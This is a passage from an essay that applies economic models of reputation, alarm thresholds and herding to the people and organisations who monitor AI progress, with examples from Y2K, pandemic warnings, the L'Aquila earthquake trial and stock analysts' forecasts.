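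More monitors would not solve the problem by themselves. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts with independent errors face the same incentives in a group as they do alone, even if they care about how they compare with the others. What the audience does with its opinion of the experts may matter more. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* examines an audience that chooses between an expert and a quack, and finds that the expert's truth-telling is then robust. A funder deciding which of two monitors to support may therefore hear more of the truth than a reader who only forms an opinion of one.

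How much detail an expert can convey depends on the kind of evidence. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) considers signals from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the direction of the evidence and the size gives its strength. The expert can then communicate at most two different messages, which can convey direction but never strength. This limit depends partly on the model's mathematical assumptions, since the paper also constructs a case with three messages by changing how uninformed experts' signals behave.

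When signals can be only moderately informative, experts may be unable to convey even the direction of their evidence. Ottaviani and Sørensen apply this kind of evidence to a question with two possible answers. With an expected ability of one half, the expert can communicate only if the prior is between about 49.3% and 50.7%, whereas the yes-or-no model allows honesty from 25% to 75% at the same expected ability. With this kind of evidence, no expert can say anything credible when the prior is below one third or above two thirds, however good their reputation. This is because some expert always has evidence right at the boundary between the two messages and must find them equally attractive. The boundary can shift with the prior, but the audience then reads each message differently, which cancels most of the benefit.

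A strong prior also changes the direction of the distortion. In this model, when the audience is nearly sure the answer is positive, even an expert with a positive signal wants to claim a stronger one. So if readers became convinced that AI progress was accelerating, a monitor with mild evidence of acceleration could gain by overstating it.

### Simple advice by choice

In the models so far, experts are vague because readers would not believe anything more exact. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) describes experts who choose to be vague. An expert recommends an action to a client and decides whether to attach a condition, such as "only if these symptoms develop". The condition helps to predict whether the action will turn out well only if the expert is competent. A recommendation without a condition is right half the time whoever gives it, so the client learns nothing from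 it about the expert.

Suppose the expert is equally likely to be competent or not, and that conditional advice is right 90% of the time from a competent expert and 50% of the time from an incompetent one. The advice is then right 70% of the time overall, which is much better for the client than 50%. The client's probability that the expert is competent rises from 50% to 64% if the advice proves right and falls to 17% if it proves wrong. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is still 50%, so an expert who valued every percentage point equally would include the condition. Only an expert who minds losing reputation more than they enjoy gaining it has a reason to leave it out.

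How strong that dislike must be depends on how the client treats failure. Davies tries a payoff that rises with the square root of reputation, so that each further gain is worth less. On that assumption, the expert in this example drops the condition only if a perfect reputation is worth more than about 8.5 times as much as being right once. That requirement is demanding, although Davies calculates that ten future assignments, discounted at 5% each, would be worth about 7.6 times the present one. If the expert instead loses the job whenever reputation falls below its starting level, the requirement is only two thirds of the value of being right once, because a plain recommendation never leads to dismissal. A funder that would dismiss a monitor after one bad call should therefore expect bland reports. Davies suggests guaranteeing the expert's position or hiring the expert for a single job,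 since either removes the risk.

The argument assumes that experts do not know whether they are competent and that clients cannot tell when a condition is missing. Davies had in mind the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the public could not have known which medical conditions mattered. The second assumption fits AI monitoring less well, because other researchers know that an estimate may depend on the choice of tasks or on growth in computing power, and would notice if a monitor ignored these factors. Unlike hedges, which make a claim harder to refute, Davies's conditions make it more specific and so easier to refute.

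The pressure reverses if competence is defined differently. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models a setting in which some questions are impossible to answer and only competent experts can tell which ones. Experts are then reluctant to admit ignorance because it makes them look incompetent. People who monitor AI progress could feel both pressures, since it takes skill to measure acceleration and also to recognise when the data cannot settle the question.

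The expert may also soften the recommendation. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) describes an adviser who holds back from recommending risky actions because visible failures damage a reputation for ability. A monitor under the same pressure could publish an alarming estimate in full and still avoid recommending any costly response.

### Telling shading from honest caution

Even honest forecasters underestimate surprising events, though people often accuse those who do of protecting themselves. An outcome is the honest forecast plus an error the forecaster could not have predicted, so outcomes must vary more than honest forecasts do. In the example, honest monitors' published estimates will average 1.5 for laboratories whose true speed-up turns out to be 2. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes this pattern for herding.

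A fairer test is to group the laboratories by the number the monitor published. When honest monitors publish 1.5, the true speed-ups should average 1.5. If monitors were shading their estimates as in the example, the true speed-ups would average 1.5 where they had published 1.25, and readers could see that the published numbers had been too close to 1. However, a monitor that sent only coarse reports would pass this test, because such reports are unbiased.

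Sorting forecasts by outcome and sorting them by forecast can lead to opposite conclusions. Marinovic and colleagues examined 1,318 forecasts of annual US economic growth between 1972 and 2004, collected by *Business Week*. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, against 2.2 for actual growth, and they tended to be too low in years of high growth. They therefore look timid when sorted by outcome. But the correlation between the forecasts and their errors (forecast minus outcome) was 0.41, so high forecasts tended to be too high, which is the opposite of what shading would produce.

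Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, refine the test by separating public from private information. A forecaster who shades toward the common expectation gives public information too much weight. They found that forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey, gave it too little weight and relied too heavily on their own information. They found no such errors in the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's staff, which stay confidential for five years, and conclude that the professionals were trying to stand out. This is good evidence that a concern for reputation does not always pull forecasts toward the common expectation. It is weaker evidence about monitors of AI progress, who are fewer than economic forecasters and whose estimates are much harder to check against an outcome.

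Agreement among forecasters doesn't prove shading either, because honest forecasters with poor signals all stay close to the prior and therefore to each other. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and a signal error of 1.5, the weight w is only 0.1. Honest estimates of the same speed-up would then have a standard deviation of only 0.15 but miss the truth by about 0.47.

Readers can also create understatement by averaging honest reports. Suppose ten monitors have independent signals that average 2, and each signal is as precise as the prior, as before. Their honest estimates average 1.5, but each estimate includes the same prior, so the average gives it far too much weight. Someone who saw all ten signals and counted the prior once would estimate (1 + 10 × 2)/11, or about 1.91. Monitors who all rely on the same benchmark scores share some of their errors, so their combined evidence would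 support a lower figure.

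## Unequal blame for false alarms and missed events

The models that produce shading and vagueness assume that the audience judges the monitor whatever it reports. Real audiences often check only alarms. When a monitor announces acceleration, readers can check its dated, public claim a year later, but if it withholds the same evidence, they have no claim to check and won't notice the mistake unless the event is too large to miss. The amount of evidence a monitor requires before it warns therefore depends on which mistakes its audience punishes.

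### When nobody checks silence

In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, the economists Georgy Lukyanov and Anna Vlasova describe an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Outsiders can learn something about the expert only if the organization tries the risky option. The paper is about treatments, product launches and reforms, so treating an alarm as the risky recommendation is an adaptation. But the incentives are similar, since an alarm can be proved right or wrong in public, while silence leaves the monitor's reputation unchanged.

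Let S be the gain in reputation from an alarm that proves right, F the change in reputation from a false alarm (a negative number), and b any bonus for success, such as new funding. If the event has probability p, an alarm brings the monitor p(S + b) + (1 − p)F on average, and silence brings nothing. The monitor therefore warns when

p > −F/(S + b − F)

With S = 1, F = −3 and no bonus, the alarm threshold is 75%. A bonus of 2 lowers it to 50%. A monitor that put the chance of acceleration at 60% would therefore warn with the bonus but keep quiet without it. Better evidence makes a high probability easier to reach but does not change the threshold. Caring twice as much about reputation doubles S and F. This leaves the threshold at 75% without a bonus, but raises it from 50% to 60% with the bonus of 2.

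*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) explains why a false alarm can hurt an adviser's reputation more than a correct one helps it, even without bias or risk aversion. Suppose an adviser recommends every project with at least an even chance of success, as the organization would like. In the paper's illustration, a success raises the adviser's reputation from 50% to 56%, and a failure lowers it to 40%. An adviser who recommends a project with exactly an even chance therefore expects to end up at 48%, but would have stayed at 50% by saying nothing. The expected loss arises because the audience judges the project by the average success rate of recommended projects, 62.5%, while the adviser knows this one's chance is only even.

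The effect in their illustration is modest because the adviser also has a stake in the projects. The threshold rises from 50% to about 52.5%, and the adviser recommends 45% of projects instead of 50%. Without that stake, the adviser would eventually recommend nothing, because each rise in the threshold improves the average recommendation, so the weakest remaining one again compares badly and the threshold rises further.

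In this model, the remedy that requires the least compensation is protecting the adviser after a failure. In the alarm example, raising the adviser's payoff from failure, F, from −3 to −1 lowers the threshold to 50%, just as a success bonus of 2 does. But if 70% of the resulting alarms prove right, the bonus averages 1.4 per alarm and the protection only 0.6. Private review can also help, because the adviser loses less than in a public failure if colleagues stop a weak recommendation and outsiders cannot tell this from silence. But a publicly announced veto damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failed project would.

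### Adding blame for silence

Lukyanov and Vlasova attach no penalty to silence. To add one, suppose that a monitor that said nothing loses M if the event happens. Silence now brings −pM on average, so the monitor warns when p(S + b) + (1 − p)F is greater than −pM. Rearranging gives

p > −F/(S + b + M − F)

A penalty M for a missed event has the same effect on the decision to warn as an equal bonus b for a correct warning. With S = 1, F = −3, b = 0 and M = 12, the threshold for warning is 3/16, or about 19%.

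| Blame for a missed event (M) | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 12 | 19% |
| 26 | 10% |
| 296 | 1% |

Blame for misses leads a monitor to warn too often once it pushes the warning threshold below C/L, the probability at which a precaution is worth its cost. If C/L is 25%, a monitor facing M = 12 will warn when the probability is only 20%, and acting on such warnings will cost the audience more than it saves on average. If C/L is 1%, the same monitor will warn far too rarely, and correcting this would take blame for misses about a hundred times as heavy as the penalty for a false alarm. So an audience that punishes misses severely may hear too many warnings about dangers that are expensive to guard against, and too few about catastrophes that are cheap to guard against.

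Audiences may also give a monitor credit, R, for correctly staying silent. A monitor who raises a false alarm then loses R as well as suffering the damage F, and the threshold becomes (R − F)/(R − F + S + b + M). In Ottaviani and Sørensen's yes-or-no model, R equals S and M equals −F, so the threshold is 50% when there is no bonus.

### Caution among the well regarded

Lukyanov and Vlasova find that experts with better reputations can need stronger evidence before recommending a risk. This happens if a failure costs more as reputation rises and the gain from success does not grow enough to compensate. In symbols, with p̄ for the threshold and ΔS and ΔF for the changes in S and F as reputation rises a little, the condition is

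p̄ΔS + (1 − p̄)ΔF ≤ 0

Suppose good monitors' alarms are right 80% of the time and weak monitors' alarms 40% of the time. If the audience gives a little-known monitor a 20% chance of being good, a correct alarm raises that chance to 33% and a false one lowers it to 8%. If the audience gives a famous monitor an 80% chance, a correct alarm raises it to only 89%, because the audience already expected the alarm to be right, while a false one lowers it to 57%. Putting these changes into the formula gives thresholds of 48% for the little-known monitor and 72% for the famous one.

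The condition is an assumption and may not hold. Lukyanov and Vlasova try to derive it from normally distributed signals, but in their derivation an expert who starts with a better reputation ends up with a worse one after the same failure, which contradicts Bayes' rule. They also give a case in which the best-regarded experts take the most risk because success becomes much more rewarding as reputation rises. Blame for silence could have the same effect on monitors. Readers presumably expect the best-known evaluators to see acceleration coming, so M may be largest for them. For example, Mowshowitz complained that METR had failed to anticipate acceleration, but he would have had little reason to make that complaint about an obscure blogger.

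### Alarms that prevent the event

If a laboratory slowed its automated research because of a warning, its progress might then look normal, and the warning might look mistaken. Suppose a monitor puts the chance of some harm at 60% and issues a warning, which prompts precautions that prevent the harm nine times out of ten. In 100 such cases, the harm would not have occurred in 40 anyway, the precautions prevent it in 54, and it occurs in six. When the harm does not occur, the probability that it would have occurred without the precautions is 54/94, or 57%. This is close to the original 60%, so the audience has learned almost nothing about whether the danger was real.

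An audience that counts every quiet outcome as a false alarm discourages warnings of this kind. With S = 1, F = −3 and no blame for silence, the monitor would never warn, however sure it was, because even a certain danger would lead to a visible event only one time in ten after a warning. With M = 12, it would warn when the probability of danger was above 24%, compared with 19% if precautions did nothing. An audience that credits every quiet outcome to the warning creates the opposite problem, because no alarm can then count as false and the monitor gains by warning about anything.

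*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) examines a different difficulty for careful audiences. Suppose an adviser warns an engineer that a project will need unusually intensive work. If the engineer uses the standard method anyway, the project fails exactly when the warning was correct. If the engineer follows the warning, the project succeeds whether or not the warning was correct, and in the paper's worked example the warning then receives an outside assessment only one time in a hundred. People follow the warnings of trusted advisers, so they rarely find out whether those warnings were right.

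Advisers in this model prefer to avoid tests because each gain in reputation is worth less to them than the last. In the worked example, an adviser whose first warning has just proved correct withholds the next project. The next engineer then gets no practice with the standard method, finds it slightly more expensive, and follows the warning in full. An adviser of low ability can expect 500 further projects to pass before occasional assessments bring back the standard method. Prevention can therefore keep poor advisers from being found out, as well as denying good ones credit.

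Even a forecaster judged purely on accuracy may understate a danger when the forecast prompts action. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) attributes this to uncertainty about how strongly people will respond. In a simplified example, damage will be 12 if nobody acts, and the response is equally likely to have no effect or to reduce the damage by twice the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 6, damage will be 12 or 0. The forecast is right on average but always misses by 6, for a squared error of 36. If the forecaster publishes 4.8, damage will be 12 or 2.4, and the average squared error falls to 28.8. A bigger forecast provokes a bigger and less predictable response, so the forecaster can lower the average squared error by publishing a number below the expected damage.

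Average damage in the second case is 7.2, well above the published 4.8. An outsider who compared published numbers with average outcomes, normally a fair test for shading, would wrongly suspect the forecaster of protecting a reputation. The bias disappears if the forecaster knows exactly how people will respond.

### The year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute over a warning that people acted on is about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Programmers had saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so computers might mistake 2000 for 1900. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem, and then very little went wrong.

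*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending on Y2K had been necessary. Many who did the work agree. Thomas (2017), who led Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K services, recalls a growing feeling afterwards that the problem had been a myth or a scam. Frances Coppola, who had run teams of programmers at an insurance company, told BBC News (*Millennium bug*) that outsiders doubted the problem only because the repairs had been so good.

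In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin, who had argued in 1999 that the danger was overstated, looked at places that had made few repairs. He reported that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country had no serious failures, and that unprepared small businesses and schools had few problems. He also noted that the consultancy Gartner had expected about 35% of failures to occur during 1999, but no critical system failed that year. He concluded that most of the money had been wasted and that organizations should have repaired critical systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed.

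Defenders of the repairs question the comparison. Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the research company IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission replied that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology. Quiggin points out that this reply does not apply to Italy. The Senate committee called the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising" and suggested that other countries had made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realized. It added that nobody had an incentive to report failures. Official returns from 32 countries listed no failures, even though reliable news services had reported some.

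The committee's own figures support part of Quiggin's case. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of the chips embedded in equipment would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that only 0.001% would. On this evidence, it made sense to repair critical systems but not to check every fax machine.

Quiggin attributes the excess to how people expected blame to fall. Anyone who argued for fixing faults as they appeared stood to gain little and risked blame, or a lawsuit, if a system failed. Arguing for complete repairs was safe, because a quiet New Year could always be attributed to them. In terms of the threshold, F was close to zero and M was very large, so almost any probability justified an alarm. R was also close to zero. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin says that sceptics received "vindication, but no credit", and that hardly anyone has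 changed their mind.

### What happened to the people who warned or reassured

In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and infected more than 200 others. David Sencer, director of the US Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths, which is the reasoning behind a low C/L. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse. The extra risk was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. No epidemic came, and the incoming administration removed Sencer in early 1977. Thirty years later, he still maintained that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

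The World Health Organization (WHO) faced milder consequences after it declared a pandemic of H1N1 flu on 11 June 2009. The virus spread around the world, but most cases were mild, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO of overstating the danger, and journalists reported that some of its advisers had links to drug companies. In 2011 a review committee found no evidence of misconduct, but it criticized WHO for concealing the names of its emergency advisers. Margaret Chan, the director-general who had declared the pandemic, won a second term in 2012.

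WHO warned of an H1N1 influenza pandemic in 2009, and one did occur, but critics still treated the warning as a false alarm because the pandemic was less severe than people had feared. Its severity was also hard to establish, since laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths but researchers later estimated between 150,000 and 575,000. A monitor that correctly announced that AI progress was accelerating could be treated similarly if the consequences were mild or slow to appear.

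Small tremors had shaken L'Aquila, Italy, for months when a government commission of experts met there on 31 March 2009. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, said that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

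Prosecutors accused the scientists of assessing the risk superficially and giving assurances that led people to stay indoors, not of failing to predict the earthquake. Shortly before the earthquake, the authorities had reported Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician who was predicting earthquakes from radon gas, to the police for spreading alarm. An expert in L'Aquila could get into legal trouble for either warning or reassuring people, and was probably safest saying nothing definite.

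These cases are famous because the blame was public, so they are a poor guide to how large F and M usually are. But they suggest that blame depends on more than whether the event occurred. Sencer's programme harmed some of the people it was meant to protect, and De Bernardinis made a specific claim that proved disastrously wrong. A monitor that had stayed silent would have been harder to blame in either case.

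### Alarms for people with different costs

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) ran an experiment on how people respond to different kinds of forecast when precautions cost some of them more than others. The forecasts came from software with no reputation to protect, so the experiment shows how users behave but not what forecasters would do.

In the main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds. In each round, they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. Paying cost some students 25 tokens and others 75. The probability of the loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%, so without a forecast, students charged 25 tokens did best by always paying and those charged 75 did best by never paying. Some students saw the exact probability in each round, some saw only advice to pay or to take the risk, some saw both, and the rest saw neither.

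| | Paying costs 25 | Paying costs 75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best choice without a forecast** | Pay | Take the risk |
| **Departed from it when the forecast justified doing so** | | |
| Probability only | 94% | 88% |
| Advice only | 68% | 62% |
| Both | 91% | 82% |
| **Kept to it when the forecast supported it** | | |
| Probability only | 78% | 81% |
| Advice only | 87% | 86% |
| Both | 83% | 83% |

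Students who had to pay 75 for the precaution were in the position of people hearing a warning, because the forecast sometimes called for an expensive step they would normally skip. They took it 88% of the time when they saw the probability and 62% of the time when they saw only advice. Advice worked better when the advice was to carry on as usual. Earlier wrong forecasts made students less willing to depart from their usual choice, especially when they had seen only advice. A follow-up study found little evidence that explaining how the advice was calculated could replace giving the probability.

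Bolton and Katok matched the advice to each student's own cost. A public alarm cannot do this, so bare alarms may perform even worse outside the laboratory. Publishing a probability lets each reader compare it with their own C/L. It may also reduce the monitor's penalty when the event doesn't happen, because a year without it does not refute a forecast of 31%. Unlike readers of AI monitors, however, the students always saw correct probabilities.

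## Repeating what other monitors say

A monitor working alone can slant its reports only toward what its audience expects. When several monitors report on the same question, each may also repeat what the others have published. The value of their agreement as evidence therefore depends on whether they reached it independently.

Monitors may agree because they have the same evidence. Devenow and Welch (1996) point out that many investors may buy a "hot" stock at once because they all received the same information. Monitors may also learn from one another. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, changed their forecasts after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which was reasonable because METR had seen internal data that they had not. Finally, a monitor may repeat the common view because disagreeing could damage its reputation, which economists call reputational herding.

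### Three monitors in a row

This example uses the earlier yes-or-no model, with a 40% prior that some laboratory is accelerating. Several monitors report one after another, and everyone hears each report. Each monitor's signal is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. At that accuracy, a monitor can report honestly as long as the public belief just before its report is between 20% and 80%. The first monitor is therefore honest, because the public belief starts at 40%.

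If the first monitor reports "no", the public belief falls to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

If the second monitor gets a positive signal, it cancels the first monitor's negative one and brings the second monitor's estimate back to 40%, so "no" is still the safer report. The second monitor would also say "no" after a negative signal, so the audience learns nothing from its report. The public belief stays at 14%, and every later monitor faces the same choice and also says "no".

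It takes two "yes" reports to start a run of them. After the first, the public belief in acceleration is 73%, and the second monitor can still report honestly. If it also reports "yes", the belief rises to 91%. A third monitor with a negative signal would then put the probability of acceleration at 73% and report "yes" despite its signal.

| Reports so far | Public belief in acceleration | Next monitor's report |
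|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Honest |
| "No" | 14% | "No" whatever it sees |
| "Yes" | 73% | Honest |
| "Yes", "no" | 40% | Honest |
| "Yes", "yes" | 91% | "Yes" whatever it sees |

Ten reports of "no" in a row therefore provide only as much evidence as one. A reader who treated them as independent would put the chance of acceleration at about one in 1.6 million, when it is one in seven. All nine later monitors might have seen signs of acceleration and still reported "no".

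Such mistakes would be common. When a laboratory is accelerating, the first monitor wrongly says "no" 20% of the time and everyone follows. In another 16% of cases, the first two reports cancel out and the sequence starts again. The monitors therefore eventually agree on the wrong answer with probability 0.2/(1 − 0.16), or about 24%. When the laboratory is not accelerating, they wrongly agree on "yes" about 5% of the time. Across both cases, ten monitors reporting in sequence lead the audience to the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 80% for a single monitor. If all ten had revealed their signals, a majority vote, with ties counting as "no", would have been right 98% of the time.

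Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that people who cared only about choosing correctly, and not about reputation, could produce the same sequence when signals are yes-or-no and both kinds of error are equally harmful. The two motives lead to different reports when one error is more harmful than the other. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 25%, and monitors who care only about harm warn whenever their estimate exceeds that. After one "no", a second monitor with a positive signal would warn, because its estimate is 40%. These monitors would still copy each other, but they would be quicker to copy a warning. A single "yes" would make all the others warn, since even a negative signal would leave the next monitor's estimate at 40%.

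A monitor that is only learning from others can publish its own evidence next to its conclusion. It could write that its data suggested acceleration, but that it still thought acceleration unlikely given earlier reports. A monitor worried about its reputation would rather not mention that its data pointed to acceleration, because this suggests that the data were wrong.

A monitor with better evidence can break a run of matching reports. After a single "no", a monitor whose signals are right at least 86% of the time can report honestly. After two reports of "yes", it would need to be right 91% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen also give an example in which a few signals are conclusive. In that case, any monitor with conclusive evidence against the common view reports it, so each further agreement shows that one more monitor has found no such evidence, and a long run of agreement supports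 the common view. An evaluator inside a laboratory might occasionally find conclusive evidence, but a monitor reading public benchmark scores probably won't.

### Wrong together or wrong alone

The monitors in that sequence make independent errors. Scharfstein and Stein instead studied what happens when able people tend to see the same thing. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes the result as a "sharing-the-blame" effect. Able managers receive identical signals, which may be wrong, while less able managers receive only noise. Two able managers can therefore be wrong together, but they never disagree, so a disagreement shows that at least one of them is not able.

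To put numbers on this, take two monitors, each equally likely to be able or weak. Able monitors all see the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and weak monitors might as well toss a coin. The prior is 50%, and the first monitor has reported "no". If the audience takes the second monitor's report at face value, it will later put the probability that this monitor is able at one of four values:

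| Second monitor's report | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 65% | 46% |
| Contradicts the first | 53% | 13% |

A monitor's reputation starts at 50%. It falls to 46% if both monitors are wrong, and to 13% if only that monitor is wrong. Being right also raises its reputation less when the other monitor is wrong. A second monitor whose signal contradicts the first report considers both answers equally likely. It can expect a reputation of 56% if it repeats the first report and 33% if it reports its own signal, so it repeats the first report. An audience that understood this would learn nothing from the second report and would leave the second monitor's reputation at 50%.

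If the monitors' errors were independent, the second monitor's reputation would go to 62% if it proved right and 29% if it proved wrong, whatever the first had said, so it would have no reason to prefer either report. Scharfstein and Stein therefore thought herding required correlated errors, but Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the monitor is indifferent only at one exact prior, which is 50% here. At a prior of 40%, as in the example of the three monitors, herding begins without any correlation, and correlated errors make it stronger.

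A monitor with private reasons to trust its own ability can avoid repeating the first report. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, the second monitor in this example can credibly contradict the first if it believes there is more than a 67% chance that it is able. If the monitors' errors were independent, the threshold would be 55%. But once contradicting the first report signals confidence, some less confident monitors will contradict it too, even when they would do better to follow it.

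Monitors of AI progress often use the same benchmarks, but that alone isn't enough for this explanation to apply to them. Sharing the blame works only if able monitors agree with each other more than weak ones do, and a flawed benchmark misleads both. Ten monitors who honestly reported the same benchmark result would all agree. If the benchmark were right 80% of the time, their ten reports of "yes" would justify raising a 40% prior only to 73%, the same as a single report would.

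The mechanism fits better where the skill is in the analysis, as in estimating Anthropic's speed-up. Competent analysts would presumably correct for the same known problems in the benchmarks and reach similar figures, while careless analysts' figures would vary more. A monitor whose figure was far from everyone else's would then have reason to fear that readers would assume it had made a mistake.

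Monitors have less reputational reason to agree when they have access to different data. If METR, with its access to internal data, disagreed with Epoch AI, readers could attribute the disagreement to the difference in data and think no less of either. Reputational herding is therefore more likely among forecasters and benchmark analysts who all work from public data than between them and an evaluator with access to a laboratory's internal data.

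### When contradicting others pays

Monitors compete for funding, staff and attention. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove in their Proposition 8 that competition does not make experts more independent, assuming that the experts report simultaneously and that their signals are independent given the truth and their abilities.

A monitor might benefit only if it is able and its one rival is weak. If the rival has a 50% chance of being weak, a reputation of 60% gives the monitor a 30% chance of benefiting, and a reputation of 40% gives it a 20% chance. The monitor's report can't change what the audience will think of the rival on average. The rival therefore halves the value of every reputation, and the report that was best for a lone monitor is still best.

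The proof does not cover correlated signals, or a market where the expert currently rated highest gets everything. *Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) examines a second expert who is most valuable when nobody else is able. If being the only able expert is worth enough, the second expert always contradicts the first. Otherwise, herding may result.

The two monitors with correlated signals illustrate both outcomes. If the second monitor has a contradictory signal and reports it, the audience will on average put the chance that it is the only able one at 33%. If it repeats the first monitor's report instead, that chance averages 19%, and there is a 37% chance that both are able. The second monitor therefore gains from honest disagreement only if being the only able monitor is worth at least 2.5 times as much as being one of two. Once it is worth about 11 times as much, the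 second monitor would contradict the first even when its own signal agreed, so its disagreement would be no more informative than herding.

A desire to be different can strengthen imitation. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) models people who dislike repeating others' choices. Someone who repeats a choice anyway must have had strong evidence, so the repetition is more persuasive to whoever comes next. A desire to conform has the opposite effect, because everybody knows that conformists need little evidence to agree. Two earlier models found that a cost of repeating others reduces herding, so the direction of the effect depends on the details of the model. In AI monitoring, this would mean that a well-known contrarian's endorsement of the common view deserves more weight than one from someone who always agrees.

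### Stock analysts who stray from the consensus

Much of the field evidence comes from stock analysts, who regularly forecast company earnings and soon find out whether they were right. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts far from the consensus, even after adjusting for accuracy.

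Inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this. They stayed closer to the consensus, revised their forecasts more often, and were less likely to forecast early. Forecasting late gives an analyst time to see what others have said. If the same pressure affects young AI researchers or new organisations with a single funder, it would make their reports later as well as closer to the consensus.

An analyst with weak evidence can also stay near the consensus honestly. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, and that analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer were more likely to be bold. They considered this consistent with both career concerns and differences in ability. The job losses are harder to explain by ability because Hong and colleagues had allowed for accuracy. Even so, an employer may notice weaknesses that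 don't show up in accuracy scores.

Industry awards help separate reputation from ability, because the last winner and the first runner-up are probably about equally good. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, compared award-winning analysts with runners-up of similar ability. Yan's model predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad outcome, and the results were broadly consistent with this. Lukyanov and Vlasova, by contrast, expect well-regarded experts to be cautious. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compares third-place winners with those who just missed an award, and finds that the winners became more optimistic. This shows that status changes forecasts, but not that it makes them more independent.

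Yan's model also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, which helps distinguish reputational herding from learning. An analyst who only wanted the right answer would learn less from a colleague with the same information, and so would have less reason to copy them.

Later studies disagree about how common herding is. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses, which reduce the number of analysts covering a company. If analysts want their forecasts to be close together, the forecasts should spread out after a merger, and if they want to stand apart, the forecasts should bunch together. The study finds strong evidence of a strategic incentive to herd. Other tests on stock analysts find exaggeration instead.

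Tests for herding can mislead. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) applied several to forecasts of inflation and economic growth and got conflicting results. It attributes this to forecasters differing mostly for their own reasons or through reporting errors, and hardly imitating each other. Forecasters who are slow to take in news can also look like imitators. Hong and colleagues' finding about dismissals does not depend on these tests, so the evidence that young analysts risk more by departing from the consensus is firmer than any estimate of how much analysts herd.

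### Who should speak first

The Talmud required the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, to give their opinions first in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen examined whether this rule works well when experts want to look well informed.

It keeps weaker monitors from simply repeating a stronger one. Suppose the prior is 50% and one monitor's signals are right 80% of the time, while three others' are right 70% of the time. If the strongest monitor speaks first and says "no", the public belief falls to 20%, and none of the others can report a positive signal honestly. If all three had positive signals, the audience would still hear "no" four times, even though the combined evidence would put the probability of acceleration at 76%.

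But starting with the weakest can fail too. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with four experts whose signals are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time, with the audience again starting from 50%. Suppose the first three have positive signals and the best has a negative one, so that the combined evidence favours "yes". If they speak in order of ability, the first two say "yes", and their combined evidence slightly outweighs anything the third could report, so the audience ignores the third. The best then says "no", which outweighs the first two, and the audience wrongly settles on "no". If the best speaks third instead, the "no" brings the audience's belief closer to 50%, so the audience takes the remaining expert's report into account and reaches "yes".

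When the audience leans one way, starting with the more accurate monitor may help. At a prior of 75%, a monitor with 70% accuracy cannot report a negative signal honestly, but one with 80% accuracy can. If the more accurate monitor goes first and says "no", the audience's belief drops to 43% and the other monitor becomes credible. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, which models two experts of different ability, likewise finds that starting with the more able expert generally works better. Letting the two choose when to speak works better still. With many monitors, though, that freedom might only let everyone wait for someone else.

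There may be no speaking order that gets five or more experts of nearly equal ability to all give their own views, because once two agree, the third will not voice a different view. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that replacing one expert with a better one can leave the audience worse off. A government that commissioned several assessments of the same laboratory could choose their order, but it would need a good idea of how reliable each monitor was.

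### Sealed and unsigned reports

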